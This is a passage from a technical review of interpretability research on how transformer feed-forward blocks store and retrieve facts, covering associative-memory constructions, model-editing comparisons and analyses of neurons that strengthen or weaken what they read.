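The simpler hypothesis was that individual neurons detect names directly. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, activates only when both names are present. There are too many athletes for each to have its own neuron, so each neuron would activate for several athletes and output the attributes of all of them. When the outputs of all the neurons that activate for one athlete are summed, that athlete's attributes would add up, while the unwanted attributes would differ between neurons and largely cancel out.

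Experiments contradicted this. If every neuron worked directly from the names, the five blocks would not need one another's outputs, but blocking the paths between them clearly reduced performance. A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should also matter for every fact the model can recall about him. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between two facts that both had a year as the answer.

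The third test measured where the names are combined. For a neuron's average activation E, the researchers calculated

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither name)

The result is 0 if the neuron simply adds up evidence from the two names, and 1 if it activates only for the combination. The researchers compared this quantity before and after each neuron's nonlinearity to tell whether the neuron combined the names itself or received the result from earlier blocks. Among neurons that directly affect the attention head for sports, the neurons' own nonlinearities accounted for a median of 23% of the total, so most of the recognition had already happened. The researchers had to make many choices in designing this measure and warn against relying on it too heavily, but it suggests that a good part of what the later neurons do is pass on or strengthen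 earlier results.

Under the second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the early blocks would first scramble a first name and surname into a code, or hash, that is nearly orthogonal to the code for any other full name, even one with the same surname. Later neurons could then detect the codes of, say, all baseball players and write "baseball", without also responding to one player's first name paired with another's surname.

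Several predictions of the strict version of this hypothesis failed. A hash contains no information about sport, so a linear classifier should do no better on the hashed names than on arbitrary codes until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from block to block, although it rose markedly between layers 4 and 5. Hashing should also treat known and invented names alike, but the blocks produced larger outputs for known names.

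Other evidence fits a looser version, in which the early blocks scramble names while also adding some information about sport, which later blocks reinforce. The researchers compared the blocks' outputs for pairs such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan with the outputs for the same names with surnames swapped, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A block scored 0 if its outputs for the two pairs had the same sum, and 1 if it treated the swapped names like unrelated ones. Most blocks scored 0.6 to 0.7. Blocks with shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training appears to have encouraged this scrambling. The researchers found the looser version plausible but very hard to falsify.

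The researchers did find one neuron with a clear role, in layer 5. It was more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The cosine between its read and write vectors was 0.456, so it partly strengthens a baseball signal that is already present. After the researchers removed the write direction and two other directions that promote "baseball" from its read vector, the neuron still distinguished baseball players from other athletes 83% of the time, so it must also use other information about them.

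This neuron combines retrieval and amplification, but classifying it by a single threshold would obscure this, since a cosine cutoff of 0.5 would narrowly exclude it from the strengthening neurons. It was also polysemantic, responding on Wikipedia text to apparently unrelated words such as "External" in "External Links".

The team considers its more ambitious goal, fully explaining the lookup, mostly a failure. The task itself may be partly to blame. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict which sport George Brett plays, so the network has no general rule to implement, and we have no reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps. Training only has to find weights that give the right answer for each name, and weights that spread every fact over thousands of neurons do this as well as weights that store each fact separately. The failure to find separate entries is therefore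 compatible with storage in feed-forward blocks, but it is evidence against storage in a form that can be read neuron by neuron.

### Several contributions to one answer

Part of the disagreement comes from looking for a single place where recall happens. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the same answer and that their outputs add up, so no single mechanism has to identify the answer.

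For example, suppose the representation of Michael Jordan adds 2 to the scores of "basketball" and "Chicago", and the words "plays the sport of" add 2 to "basketball", "baseball" and "football". "Basketball" then scores 4 and the other three words score 2. Removing either contribution leaves a tie, so each would appear essential in an ablation test, although neither singles out the answer by itself. *Fact Finding* suggests that its golf example worked this way, by raising the scores of all sports.

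If several components contribute to an answer, it is unclear what locating a fact means. The link between Michael Jordan and basketball may be spread over several feed-forward blocks, the weights of an attention head that extracts sports, and whichever components raise the scores of sports in general. Causal tracing, ablation and editing each pick out a different part of this process, which may be why their results agree poorly.

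Recent work has not settled how much feed-forward blocks and attention each contribute to factual recall. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, cite evidence that both store facts. In their mathematical analysis, they use a feed-forward block that they constructed to hold the facts, so their results show how a model could use such a memory but do not show that trained models have one.

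The detailed evidence also comes mostly from a narrow set of models and facts. BERT, GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia all have ungated feed-forward blocks, and nearly all the facts are short statements that link a named subject to a single attribute. In a gated block, the activation pattern that serves as ROME's key is the product of two projections of the input, and in a mixture-of-experts model, a router also determines which experts can contribute to an answer. These studies largely haven't tested how far the findings on individual neurons and layers carry over to such models.

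## How an MLP can store associations

The search for lookup neurons found no separate entries for separate facts. Several groups have studied whether a feed-forward block could store thousands of facts without such entries. They choose the block's weights by formula, then prove or measure how many facts it can hold.

### A memory in one matrix

Give each fact a key vector k for the subject and a value vector v for the answer. A linear associative memory adds up one outer product per fact:

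W = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ, and therefore Wx = Σⱼ (kⱼ · x) vⱼ

This has the same form as the sum that gradient descent writes into any linear layer, but with keys and answers in place of training inputs and error signals. Suppose the keys for France, Italy and Spain have length 1 and overlap slightly, with dot products of 0.2 (France and Italy), 0.1 (France and Spain) and 0.3 (Italy and Spain). If the three capitals have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the memory gives these scores:

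| Query | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Italy | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Spain | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The scores off the diagonal are crosstalk, the contribution of other facts to the output. Here the right answer always scores highest, by at least 0.7. Crosstalk does more harm when it accumulates. If Michael Jordan's key has a dot product of only 0.15 with each of the keys of ten baseball players, a query for Jordan gives "basketball" a score of 1 and "baseball" a score of 1.5.

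Orthogonal keys would remove the crosstalk, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random keys and values, a d × d matrix can store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, provided that no two facts share an answer. If facts share answers, the capacity may be as low as d.

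A rough calculation shows where d² comes from. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d in magnitude. Each stored fact changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/d, the product of one such dot product between keys and another between values. The signs are random, so N facts add up to about √N/d. With d = 4,096 and 100,000 facts, a typical wrong answer scores about 0.08 in magnitude and the highest scores about 0.3, well below the right answer's score of 1. With a million facts, the highest wrong score is about 1.2 and most queries fail.

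### What the nonlinearity adds

Squaring the overlaps would solve the problem with Michael Jordan. Each baseball player would contribute 0.15² = 0.0225, so "baseball" would score 0.225, well below "basketball".

A gated block can do this because its neurons multiply two readings of the input. In two dimensions, three neurons are enough, with activations x₁², x₂² and √2·x₁x₂. The keys (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8. Their activation patterns are (1, 0, 0) and (0.64, 0.36, 0.68), with a dot product of 0.64, which is 0.8². If φᵢ(k) is neuron i's activation on key k, its write vector is

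wᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢ(kⱼ) vⱼ

The block is then a linear memory whose keys are activation patterns. Each neuron's write vector is a sum of contributions from all the stored facts, so no neuron is dedicated to a single fact.

Exact squaring takes d(d + 1)/2 neurons, or 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, approximate it with fewer. They draw each neuron's read vector r and gate vector g at random and leave out the Swish function. For a key k and a query z, the average over neurons of

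(r · k)(r · z)(g · k)(g · z)

tends towards (k · z)², because the two factors involving r average to k · z and so do the two involving g. With m neurons, the error for unrelated keys is about 1/√m. A block of ordinary width, with m = 16,384, has an error of 0.008. That is only half the typical overlap of 0.016 between random keys, and far more than its square, 0.0002. At realistic widths, then, the nonlinearity reduces crosstalk much less than the ideal formula suggests.

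The larger benefit of the nonlinearity is that capacity can grow with the width of the block. A linear map from d dimensions to d dimensions has at most d² independent weights, however wide its hidden layer. Nichani and colleagues proved that a nonlinear block of hidden width m can store N facts once m × d exceeds N by logarithmic factors. Their construction uses random read vectors and raises overlaps to a power that depends on the width.

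Huang and colleagues chose the opposite design for their analysis of fine-tuning, with three neurons for each subject–answer pair and orthogonal vectors for all tokens. One neuron squares the sum of a subject and a relation. It gives 2² = 4 if both are present and 1 if only one is, so the right answer gets the highest score. The other two neurons recover the relation or the subject from the rest of the fact. This design is easy to interpret but uses many parameters. For 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, the 10,000 facts need up to 30,000 neurons, even if unused pairs get none. The vectors need at least 2,010 dimensions, so the block has about 120 million parameters, or 12,000 per fact. Huang and colleagues note that overlapping vectors would allow a far smaller block.

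Garcia and colleagues also prove that every gated block is a memory of this kind. Let a block with output matrix B map inputs x₁ to x_F to outputs y₁ to y_F, and let S be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. If S is invertible, then for every input z

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z), where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)

The function K, called a kernel, measures how similar two inputs are in the hidden layer. The identity follows because yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), so the average of yᵢφ(xᵢ)ᵀ is BS, and multiplying by S⁻¹ leaves B. Like the simpler rewriting as a sum over neurons, the identity holds even for random weights, so it is not evidence that a trained block stores facts. It helps in designing memories because it reduces the problem to choosing a kernel with little crosstalk.

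### How many facts fit

Counting the possible tables of facts gives a lower limit on the size of a memory that can store any of them. If each of F facts has F possible answers, there are F^F possible tables, so the memory needs at least F log₂ F bits. For 16,384 facts, this is 14 bits per fact, or about 229,000 bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to F log F.

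*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, November 2025) describes a construction that reaches this rate. A gated hidden layer turns each key into a short code of about log F numbers, and a random matrix expands the code into an answer vector. This works because random projection can compress F vectors to about log F dimensions and still leave them distinguishable. Capacity depended on how tightly packed the answer vectors were, and a measure of this packing predicted the capacity of both constructed and trained blocks with an R² above 0.97.

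Garcia and colleagues reached the same rate with the squared-overlap design, for keys and values spread evenly in all directions. Clustered vectors increase crosstalk and therefore the number of parameters needed. The group's most efficient version fits the hidden layer to the keys instead of drawing it at random. It needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction from 2024, but still about 6 to 10 times more than a block trained by gradient descent. "Optimal" here refers to how the size grows, and training evidently produces denser arrangements than these constructions. The result also assumes that parameters are exact real numbers. With limited precision, the total number of bits grows by another logarithmic factor.

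Vectors in real language models are not spread evenly, so the researchers also tested their construction on inputs and outputs recorded from the middle feed-forward block of Qwen3-0.6B. The constructed blocks stored up to 16,384 of these pairs with 98% recall, and the number of parameters grew as predicted. This shows that the construction can work with realistic vectors, but it provides little evidence about how Qwen's own block produced those outputs.

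Estimates of how much information trained transformers can store vary. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) cite earlier figures of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic biographies and 3.6 for random sequences. The biography figure falls to 1 bit if the model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. In their own experiments, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger sets of random facts.

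These figures measure the capacity of whole models, so they don't show whether the facts are stored in the feed-forward blocks or elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They proved that it can answer perfectly if it has either enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights to hold the facts. In their experiments, models with smaller feed-forward blocks could compensate with more attention weights, as long as attention stayed large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

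### Swapping one block for another

Inside a transformer, a memory must also handle inexact queries, because attention mixes the key with traces of other tokens. Garcia and colleagues trained a block until it answered every exact query correctly, then put it in a transformer. The transformer's accuracy lagged until the smallest margin between right and wrong answers was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues increased capacity by spreading the answer vectors apart, but the resulting blocks were more sensitive to small changes in their input, and transformers had more trouble learning to use them.

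The clearest demonstration that an MLP block can hold a model's facts comes from replacing the block. Garcia and colleagues trained a gated block with 512 neurons to match 16,384 books to their authors, then froze it. The block has about 393,000 parameters, so it stores a little over half a bit per parameter. They then trained a one-layer transformer around it on sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". To change some of the facts, they trained a new block on the complete revised list and swapped it in, leaving the rest of the transformer unchanged.

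The table shows the results after changing 10% of the authors. The score combines accuracy on changed facts, rephrased versions of them, and unchanged facts. The last column is the ratio of perplexity after the edit to perplexity before it, on all tokens except the authors' names. Unlike ROME, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit change many facts at once.

| Method | Changed facts | Unchanged facts | Score | Perplexity ratio |
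|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.482 | 0.766 | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 0.834 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 2.41 |

Comparing swapping with other editing methods is unfair, because swapping requires a full list of everything the block stores, and nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model. But swapping is a much stronger test of where the facts are stored than an edit in a trained model, since replacing the block changes the answers while the rest of the model stays the same.

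But the researchers had to design the transformer to make this work. They made each title and each author's name a single token with a frozen embedding. They also removed the residual connections, so information couldn't bypass the block, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention couldn't store facts. A small second component handled the wording of the sentences. In a related recall task, transformers that only had to answer correctly on their training facts stored two to eight times as many facts as transformers that had to work with a swapped block. Garcia and colleagues infer that attention was helping the first group store facts. Without such constraints, training doesn't favor keeping facts in one replaceable part.

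### Bigrams in feed-forward blocks, context in attention

Training can put associations in either kind of block, and Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used a two-layer transformer to study which ones end up where. Each training sequence contained a trigger token. Half the time, the trigger was followed by a generic token, which was the same in every sequence. Otherwise it was followed by a target token, drawn anew for each sequence from a vocabulary of 65 characters. Every sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict the next token. It could learn the generic token as part of a bigram, a pair of tokens that often occur together, but it could find the target only by looking back through the context.

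The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. After the researchers removed the second feed-forward block, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98, because the attention in the second layer had learned to focus on earlier targets and ignore generic tokens. When the researchers passed the trigger's embedding straight through the second feed-forward block, its output favoured the generic token. The embeddings were random and fixed, so the input contained almost none of the generic token's direction. The block therefore learned in training to perform retrieval, as defined here.

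The model also learned the bigram first during training. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simplified one-layer model. The feed-forward weights receive the trigger directly, so a few examples are enough to learn which token tends to follow it. Attention starts by averaging over the whole context, which makes its gradient much noisier, and it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the vocabulary size to learn the same association reliably.

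Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B when they replaced feed-forward matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only a matrix's strongest components. On the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. The researchers class this prompt as in-context reasoning, because the answer depends on more than the last word. But "Spain" doesn't occur in the prompt, so the model must get it from its weights. The result shows that truncation removed a generic association that competed with this fact, but it doesn't show that attention stores the fact, because much of the feed-forward weights remained in place. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, truncation raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, it lowered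 accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe a simple block that stores bigrams using one neuron per token. Each neuron reads its token's embedding and, for every possible next token, adds the logarithm of that next token's probability to its score. Since these logarithms are never positive, Wang and Sato conclude that the stored knowledge only suppresses tokens. However, that conclusion depends on where one sets zero. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the neuron adds −0.1 and −2.3 to their scores. Raising both numbers by 2.3 gives 2.2 and 0, which produce the same probabilities after the softmax but would look like promotion.

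### Facts in the embeddings

Most of these constructions treat the token embeddings as fixed, but a model also trains its embeddings, which can store facts too. Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts, with one token for each subject, relation and answer. The smallest model that learned 49,920 facts had only 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or around 150 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embeddings, which made up 99% of the parameters.

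Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a person's embedding in such a model is a sum of codes for their birthplace, occupation and other attributes, and that the feed-forward block selects the code for the attribute being asked about. They tested this by freezing a trained block, inventing new facts and setting the subjects' embeddings to encode them. The block gave many of the right answers without retraining, which it could not have done if it stored the original facts. The block also has to translate the selected code into the answer's output direction, so it does more than amplify the answer.

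When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values instead, the model had to store the facts in its other weights, and it needed at least 512 dimensions to learn 16 relations, compared with 128 when the embeddings were trained. Gradient descent can therefore learn either mechanism, and which one it learns depends on what the rest of the model can learn.

A large language model lies between these cases. It can train its embeddings, but a name such as "Michael Jordan" spans several tokens, which early blocks have to combine before the stream can hold the player's sport. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a person's attributes from the stream at the end of the person's name. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. Later blocks could therefore select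 an attribute that earlier blocks had added, but this evidence is correlational and doesn't establish that they do.

The constructions prove that a block of realistic form can store arbitrary associations efficiently without assigning particular neurons to particular facts. We don't yet know whether trained language models use the same scheme, and they differ from it in one respect. If a block has random read vectors and stores unrelated keys and values, its neurons' read and write vectors should be no more aligned than chance. Oh and colleagues found that in trained models the two are more closely related than chance would produce.

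## Neurons that add more of what they detect

Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families, with about half a billion to nine billion parameters. In the early-middle layers of all 12, the typical neuron writes partly along the direction it reads. We would not expect this overlap if a feed-forward block only stored unrelated pairs.

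This is the strongest evidence that feed-forward blocks amplify what they detect. It covers every neuron in each model, whereas people who annotate top-activating texts have to sample neurons, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what a neuron means. The calculation takes less than a minute per model, but because it uses only the weights, it doesn't show what the neurons do when the model processes text.

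### Six classes from three cosines

A gated neuron has a read vector r, a gate vector g and a write vector w, which give three pairwise cosines. The most informative is cos(r, w). When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens the residual stream's component along r, whether positive or negative, if cos(r, w) is strongly positive, and weakens it if cos(r, w) is strongly negative.

The cosine between g and w shows whether the gate also responds to the direction the neuron writes. Only its absolute value matters, because reversing both r and w flips the cosine's sign without changing the neuron's output.

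Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value is above 0.5, which produces six classes. They call strengthening "enrichment" and weakening "depletion". The last two columns are for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 feed-forward neurons.

| Class | cos(r, w) | Size of cos(g, w) | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional strengthening | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 122,347 | 34.7% |
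| Weakening | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional weakening | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | In between | Above 0.5 | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | In between | Below 0.5 | 192,377 | 54.6% |

In a conditional neuron, the gate responds to something other than the direction the neuron writes, such as whether a verb comes next. A proportional-change neuron writes along its gate vector, and the input's component along r sets the amount and sign of what it writes. Orthogonal-output neurons write a direction that neither of their read vectors detects, so one would expect to find pure retrieval in this class.

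The classification does not use the third cosine, between g and r. In the pure cases the other two cosines determine it, since if w lies along the same line as both g and r, they must lie along the same line as each other. In real neurons, the other two often don't determine it. For example, if g and r are at right angles and w lies halfway between them, w has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the neuron counts as strengthening even though it reads two different directions. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons atypical. Of the 260 unconditional strengthening neurons in OLMo-7B, 236 are atypical.

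The classes have no natural gaps between them. Many orthogonal-output neurons belong to clusters centred on a positive or negative cos(r, w) rather than zero. These neurons tend towards strengthening or weakening but fall short of the threshold, so the share of neurons in each class depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

### The results in 12 models

In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along or against a direction they read, and up to half do in layers 7 to 11 of the model's 28. Across the model, over 80% of these neurons belong to one class, conditional strengthening, which therefore contains at least a fifth of the model's neurons, far more than expected by chance. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons write along or against a direction they read.

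The median of cos(r, w), which doesn't depend on the threshold, is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers of all 12 models. Most neurons in the last layers therefore weaken what they detect at least slightly, although few of them pass the threshold.

The first layer varies much more. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional strengthening neurons. These neurons then almost disappear, but make up about 25% of layers 11 to 17 of 32. Despite these differences, the pattern recurs in models from several developers, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It may still be specific to gated models, because the early layers of GPT-2, which is ungated, contain many weakening neurons.

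### The "review" and "well" neurons

Gerstner and Schütze studied such neurons in OLMo-7B by projecting individual neurons' weight vectors onto the vocabulary and finding their strongest activations in 20 million tokens of the model's training data. The two neurons below are in layer 28 of 32, counting from 0.

| Neuron | cos(r, w) | cos(g, w) | cos(g, r) | Strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
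| "review" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 13.75 |
| "well" | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 18.63 |

The "review" neuron promotes "review" and its variants. It activated most strongly on the line break after an e-book's description, where the text continues with "Reviews". Earlier layers have presumably already made "review" a likely continuation, and the neuron detects this prediction and strengthens it. Its strongest negative activation was only −2.25.

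The "well" neuron activated most on "Oh" in a text that continues "Oh, well". Its gate vector also projects to "well", but the cosine between the gate and write vectors is only 0.41, so the neuron counts as conditional. It would be an unconditional strengthening neuron, like the one for "review", if the threshold were 0.4, and wouldn't count as strengthening at all if it were 0.6.

### Checking for one concept twice

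The "well" neuron's gate and read vectors both respond to "well", even though they point in fairly different directions. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. In their two-dimensional example, the concept lies along (1, 1), the gate vector along (1, 0) and the read vector along (0, 1), so both vectors overlap with the concept but not with each other.

The benefit becomes clear when one compares this neuron with another whose gate and read vectors are both (1, 0). The table gives their activations, Swish(g · x) × (r · x), for three inputs:

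| Input | Both vectors (1, 0) | Gate (1, 0), read (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), the concept | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, 0), overlaps with one vector | 3.52 | 0 |
| (2, −1), opposite signs on the two axes | 3.52 | −1.76 |

The neuron with identical vectors responds equally to all three inputs. It activates strongly in half of the plane, while the double-checking neuron does so in only a quarter. The smaller region matters if features overlap, as in superposition, because an unrelated feature may happen to point partly along one vector but is less likely to point along both. Double checking can also do more than block the neuron's output, since on the third input the double-checking neuron subtracts its write vector.

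More precise detection may explain why most neurons in these models have nearly orthogonal gate and read vectors, and why conditional strengthening neurons are so much more common than unconditional ones (about 470 to 1 in OLMo-7B). If the gate and read vectors detect the same concept in most conditional strengthening neurons, then "conditional" is a misleading name, and these neurons amplify in a more straightforward way than it suggests. But the evidence comes from a few neurons, and the gates of many others may detect something quite different.

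The case studies are also a poor sample of strengthening neurons. Gerstner and Schütze considered only neurons whose write vectors strongly promote or suppress a small set of tokens, and for most classes they chose the neuron with the most sharply peaked projection. Only 62 of OLMo-7B's 122,347 conditional strengthening neurons meet the criterion for promoting such a set. All six chosen neurons are in the last four layers, but strengthening neurons are most common much earlier. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that one could accuse them of cherry-picking, and that their interpretations may not apply to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers.

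### How much of the write vector is new

The cosines are almost never close to 1. One can work out how much of a write vector lies outside everything the neuron reads. If a = cos(g, w), b = cos(r, w) and c = cos(g, r), the fraction of w's squared length that lies in the plane of g and r is

(a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

This gives 52% for the "review" neuron and 38% for the "well" neuron. Even in these two neurons, which were chosen for their clarity, about half or more of the squared length lies outside the directions they read. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that such neurons add new but related information to the stream, as well as repeating what it already contains.

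For the late neurons, the new part may not mean much. The "review" neuron's weight vectors all point towards the same word, and the new part could reflect a difference between how the residual stream represents an expected word and how it must represent that word for the output matrix to promote it.

Some early neurons seem to do more than amplify what they detect. One in layer 4 of OLMo-7B activates on "Thailand". When Gerstner and Schütze projected its gate and write vectors onto the input embeddings, both gave "Thailand", but the write vector also gave "Buddha" and "Buddhist". If these projections are right, the neuron amplifies Thailand and also retrieves an association with Buddhism. Its class, conditional strengthening, describes only the amplification.

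For a neuron in the same layer that activates on "Ireland", the interpretation depends on which matrix is used to read its vectors. Projected onto the input embeddings, all three vectors have "Ireland" among their top tokens, which suggests amplification. Projected onto the output matrix, the read vector gives "Irish" and "Dublin", while the reverse of the write vector gives "UK" and "London". The neuron could be strengthening "Ireland", adding the information that Ireland is not in the UK, or both. Gerstner and Schütze describe most of these additional analyses as "quick and dirty".

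The classification can mistake a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin for a strengthening neuron if the two directions are similar. It can also miss neurons that do strengthen what they detect. One neuron in the first layer of OLMo-7B activates on "YouTube", and the top tokens of all three of its vectors are famous websites, including YouTube. It is classified as orthogonal output, but it may strengthen a concept that each vector represents differently. A clearer case of retrieval is an orthogonal-output neuron in layer 29, which detects "YouTube", lowers that word's score and promotes "views", "channels" and words beginning with "subscrib".

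### Neurons with a nearly closed gate

Even if a neuron's write vector matched its read vector perfectly, the neuron would not strengthen that direction on every input. When the gate reading is slightly negative, Swish is also slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.28 at a reading of −1.28. A conditional strengthening neuron then slightly weakens the direction it reads.

For *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded how often each neuron in OLMo-7B had a positive or negative gate reading. They found a strong negative correlation between cos(r, w) and how often the gate reading was positive. The more a neuron's weights resemble those of a strengthening neuron, the less often its gate is open.

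Models use this negative range. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) set only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity to zero in a small group of neurons. Perplexity rose substantially, and performance on two grammar benchmarks fell sharply. Doing the same to a much larger number of other neurons left grammar performance largely intact. The researchers did not select the neurons by their cosines, so this experiment can't show how much the reversal matters in strengthening neurons.

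A later study by Oh and colleagues suggests it may matter a great deal. They compared the weights with a neuron's effective reader, the average gradient of its activation over real text. In their own ungated models, the two methods agreed on whether a neuron strengthens or weakens in 96% to 99% of cases. The methods disagreed in the first blocks of OLMo-1B, one of the 12 gated models in the earlier study, where the weights suggest strengthening but the blocks' actual updates do not.

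Gates that rarely open could cause this disagreement. Suppose a conditional strengthening neuron has a gate reading of −1 on 19 tokens out of 20, and 3 on the remaining one. Swish turns these into −0.27 and 2.86, so the average multiplier on the neuron's reading along r is −0.11. On average, the neuron slightly weakens the direction it reads, even though it strongly strengthens that direction on the one token where its gate is open. The average better describes a block's usual effect on the stream, but the rare strong activation probably matters more for explaining why a model predicts "review" in a particular place.

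Oh and colleagues also looked at the 16 neurons per block with the strongest coupling between reading and writing. In OLMo-1B, strengthening neurons dominated this group only in the last block. The earlier study, however, found that most neurons in that block lean towards weakening. The two results are compatible, because 16 neurons are a tiny fraction of the block's 8,192 and the selection favours neurons with large weights and strong responses. The median neuron may therefore be a poor guide to the most influential ones.

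### Do strengthening neurons build features?

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the strengthening neurons in early-middle layers help build up the model's representation of a concept. They base this on a proposal by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, that language models process text in four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenisation: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
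2. Feature engineering: the layers up to about the middle build features from the context. Classifiers can read more and more from the stream, but projecting it onto the vocabulary shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many components convert these features into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and would add noise to the prediction.

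Lad and colleagues developed this account by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but after changes to the middle layers the models still made 72% to 95% of their original predictions, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. This robustness fits amplification, because if successive layers add to the same directions, their order should matter little and the model should tolerate losing one. But it would also fit layers that retrieve different associations independently, so it is evidence only against long chains in which each layer needs the previous one's output.

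Strengthening neurons are linked to feature engineering mainly because both occur at similar depths, and several details don't fit well. Lad and colleagues describe feature engineering as dominated by attention, with feed-forward blocks becoming more important in the next stage. Yi's first layer, which has a large share of strengthening neurons, falls in the detokenisation stage. Lad and colleagues also identified the stages only in ungated models. If feature engineering also occurs in GPT-2, where weakening neurons are common in the early layers, it probably doesn't require the pattern found in gated models.

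This hypothesis is also in tension with amplification. Building up the representation of Iron Man means adding "Marvel" and "Stark", which were largely absent from the stream before the early blocks acted. A neuron that only enlarges what it detects can't introduce them. The more strengthening neurons contribute to this process, the more they must rely on the part of their write vectors outside the read directions, which performs retrieval. Gerstner and Schütze similarly think that the late neurons in their case studies reinforce existing predictions, while the early ones may add related concepts. On this view, amplification describes the late neurons best, but strengthening neurons are most common in the early-middle layers.

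### What an intervention could add

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) did not ablate any neurons and left this test for later work. Other researchers have intervened on single neurons, but did not select them for strengthening what they detect. Arora and colleagues studied prompts that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. They took one neuron that responds to "is" in statements about state capitals and scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital, such as "Austin", to the state, such as "Texas". The result shows that a single neuron can have a large and interpretable effect, but not whether this neuron introduced the capital or amplified it.

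An experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers took the read vector of a neuron in layer 10 of an ungated model and added it to the stream in layer 8. The neuron's activation rose by 24 standard deviations, and the token its write vector promotes rose from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the neuron ablated, adding the same direction moved the token only from rank 981 to 869. About 90% of the effect therefore went through this neuron, and the figure for all 12 neurons tested was 86%.

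This neuron seems to perform retrieval, because the direction it reads did little to promote the token once the neuron was ablated. If a neuron amplifies, adding the direction should promote the token even when the neuron is ablated, and the effect should be stronger when the neuron is intact. The "review" neuron would be a good neuron to test this way. A smaller intervention would be more realistic, since an increase of 24 standard deviations is far outside the normal range.

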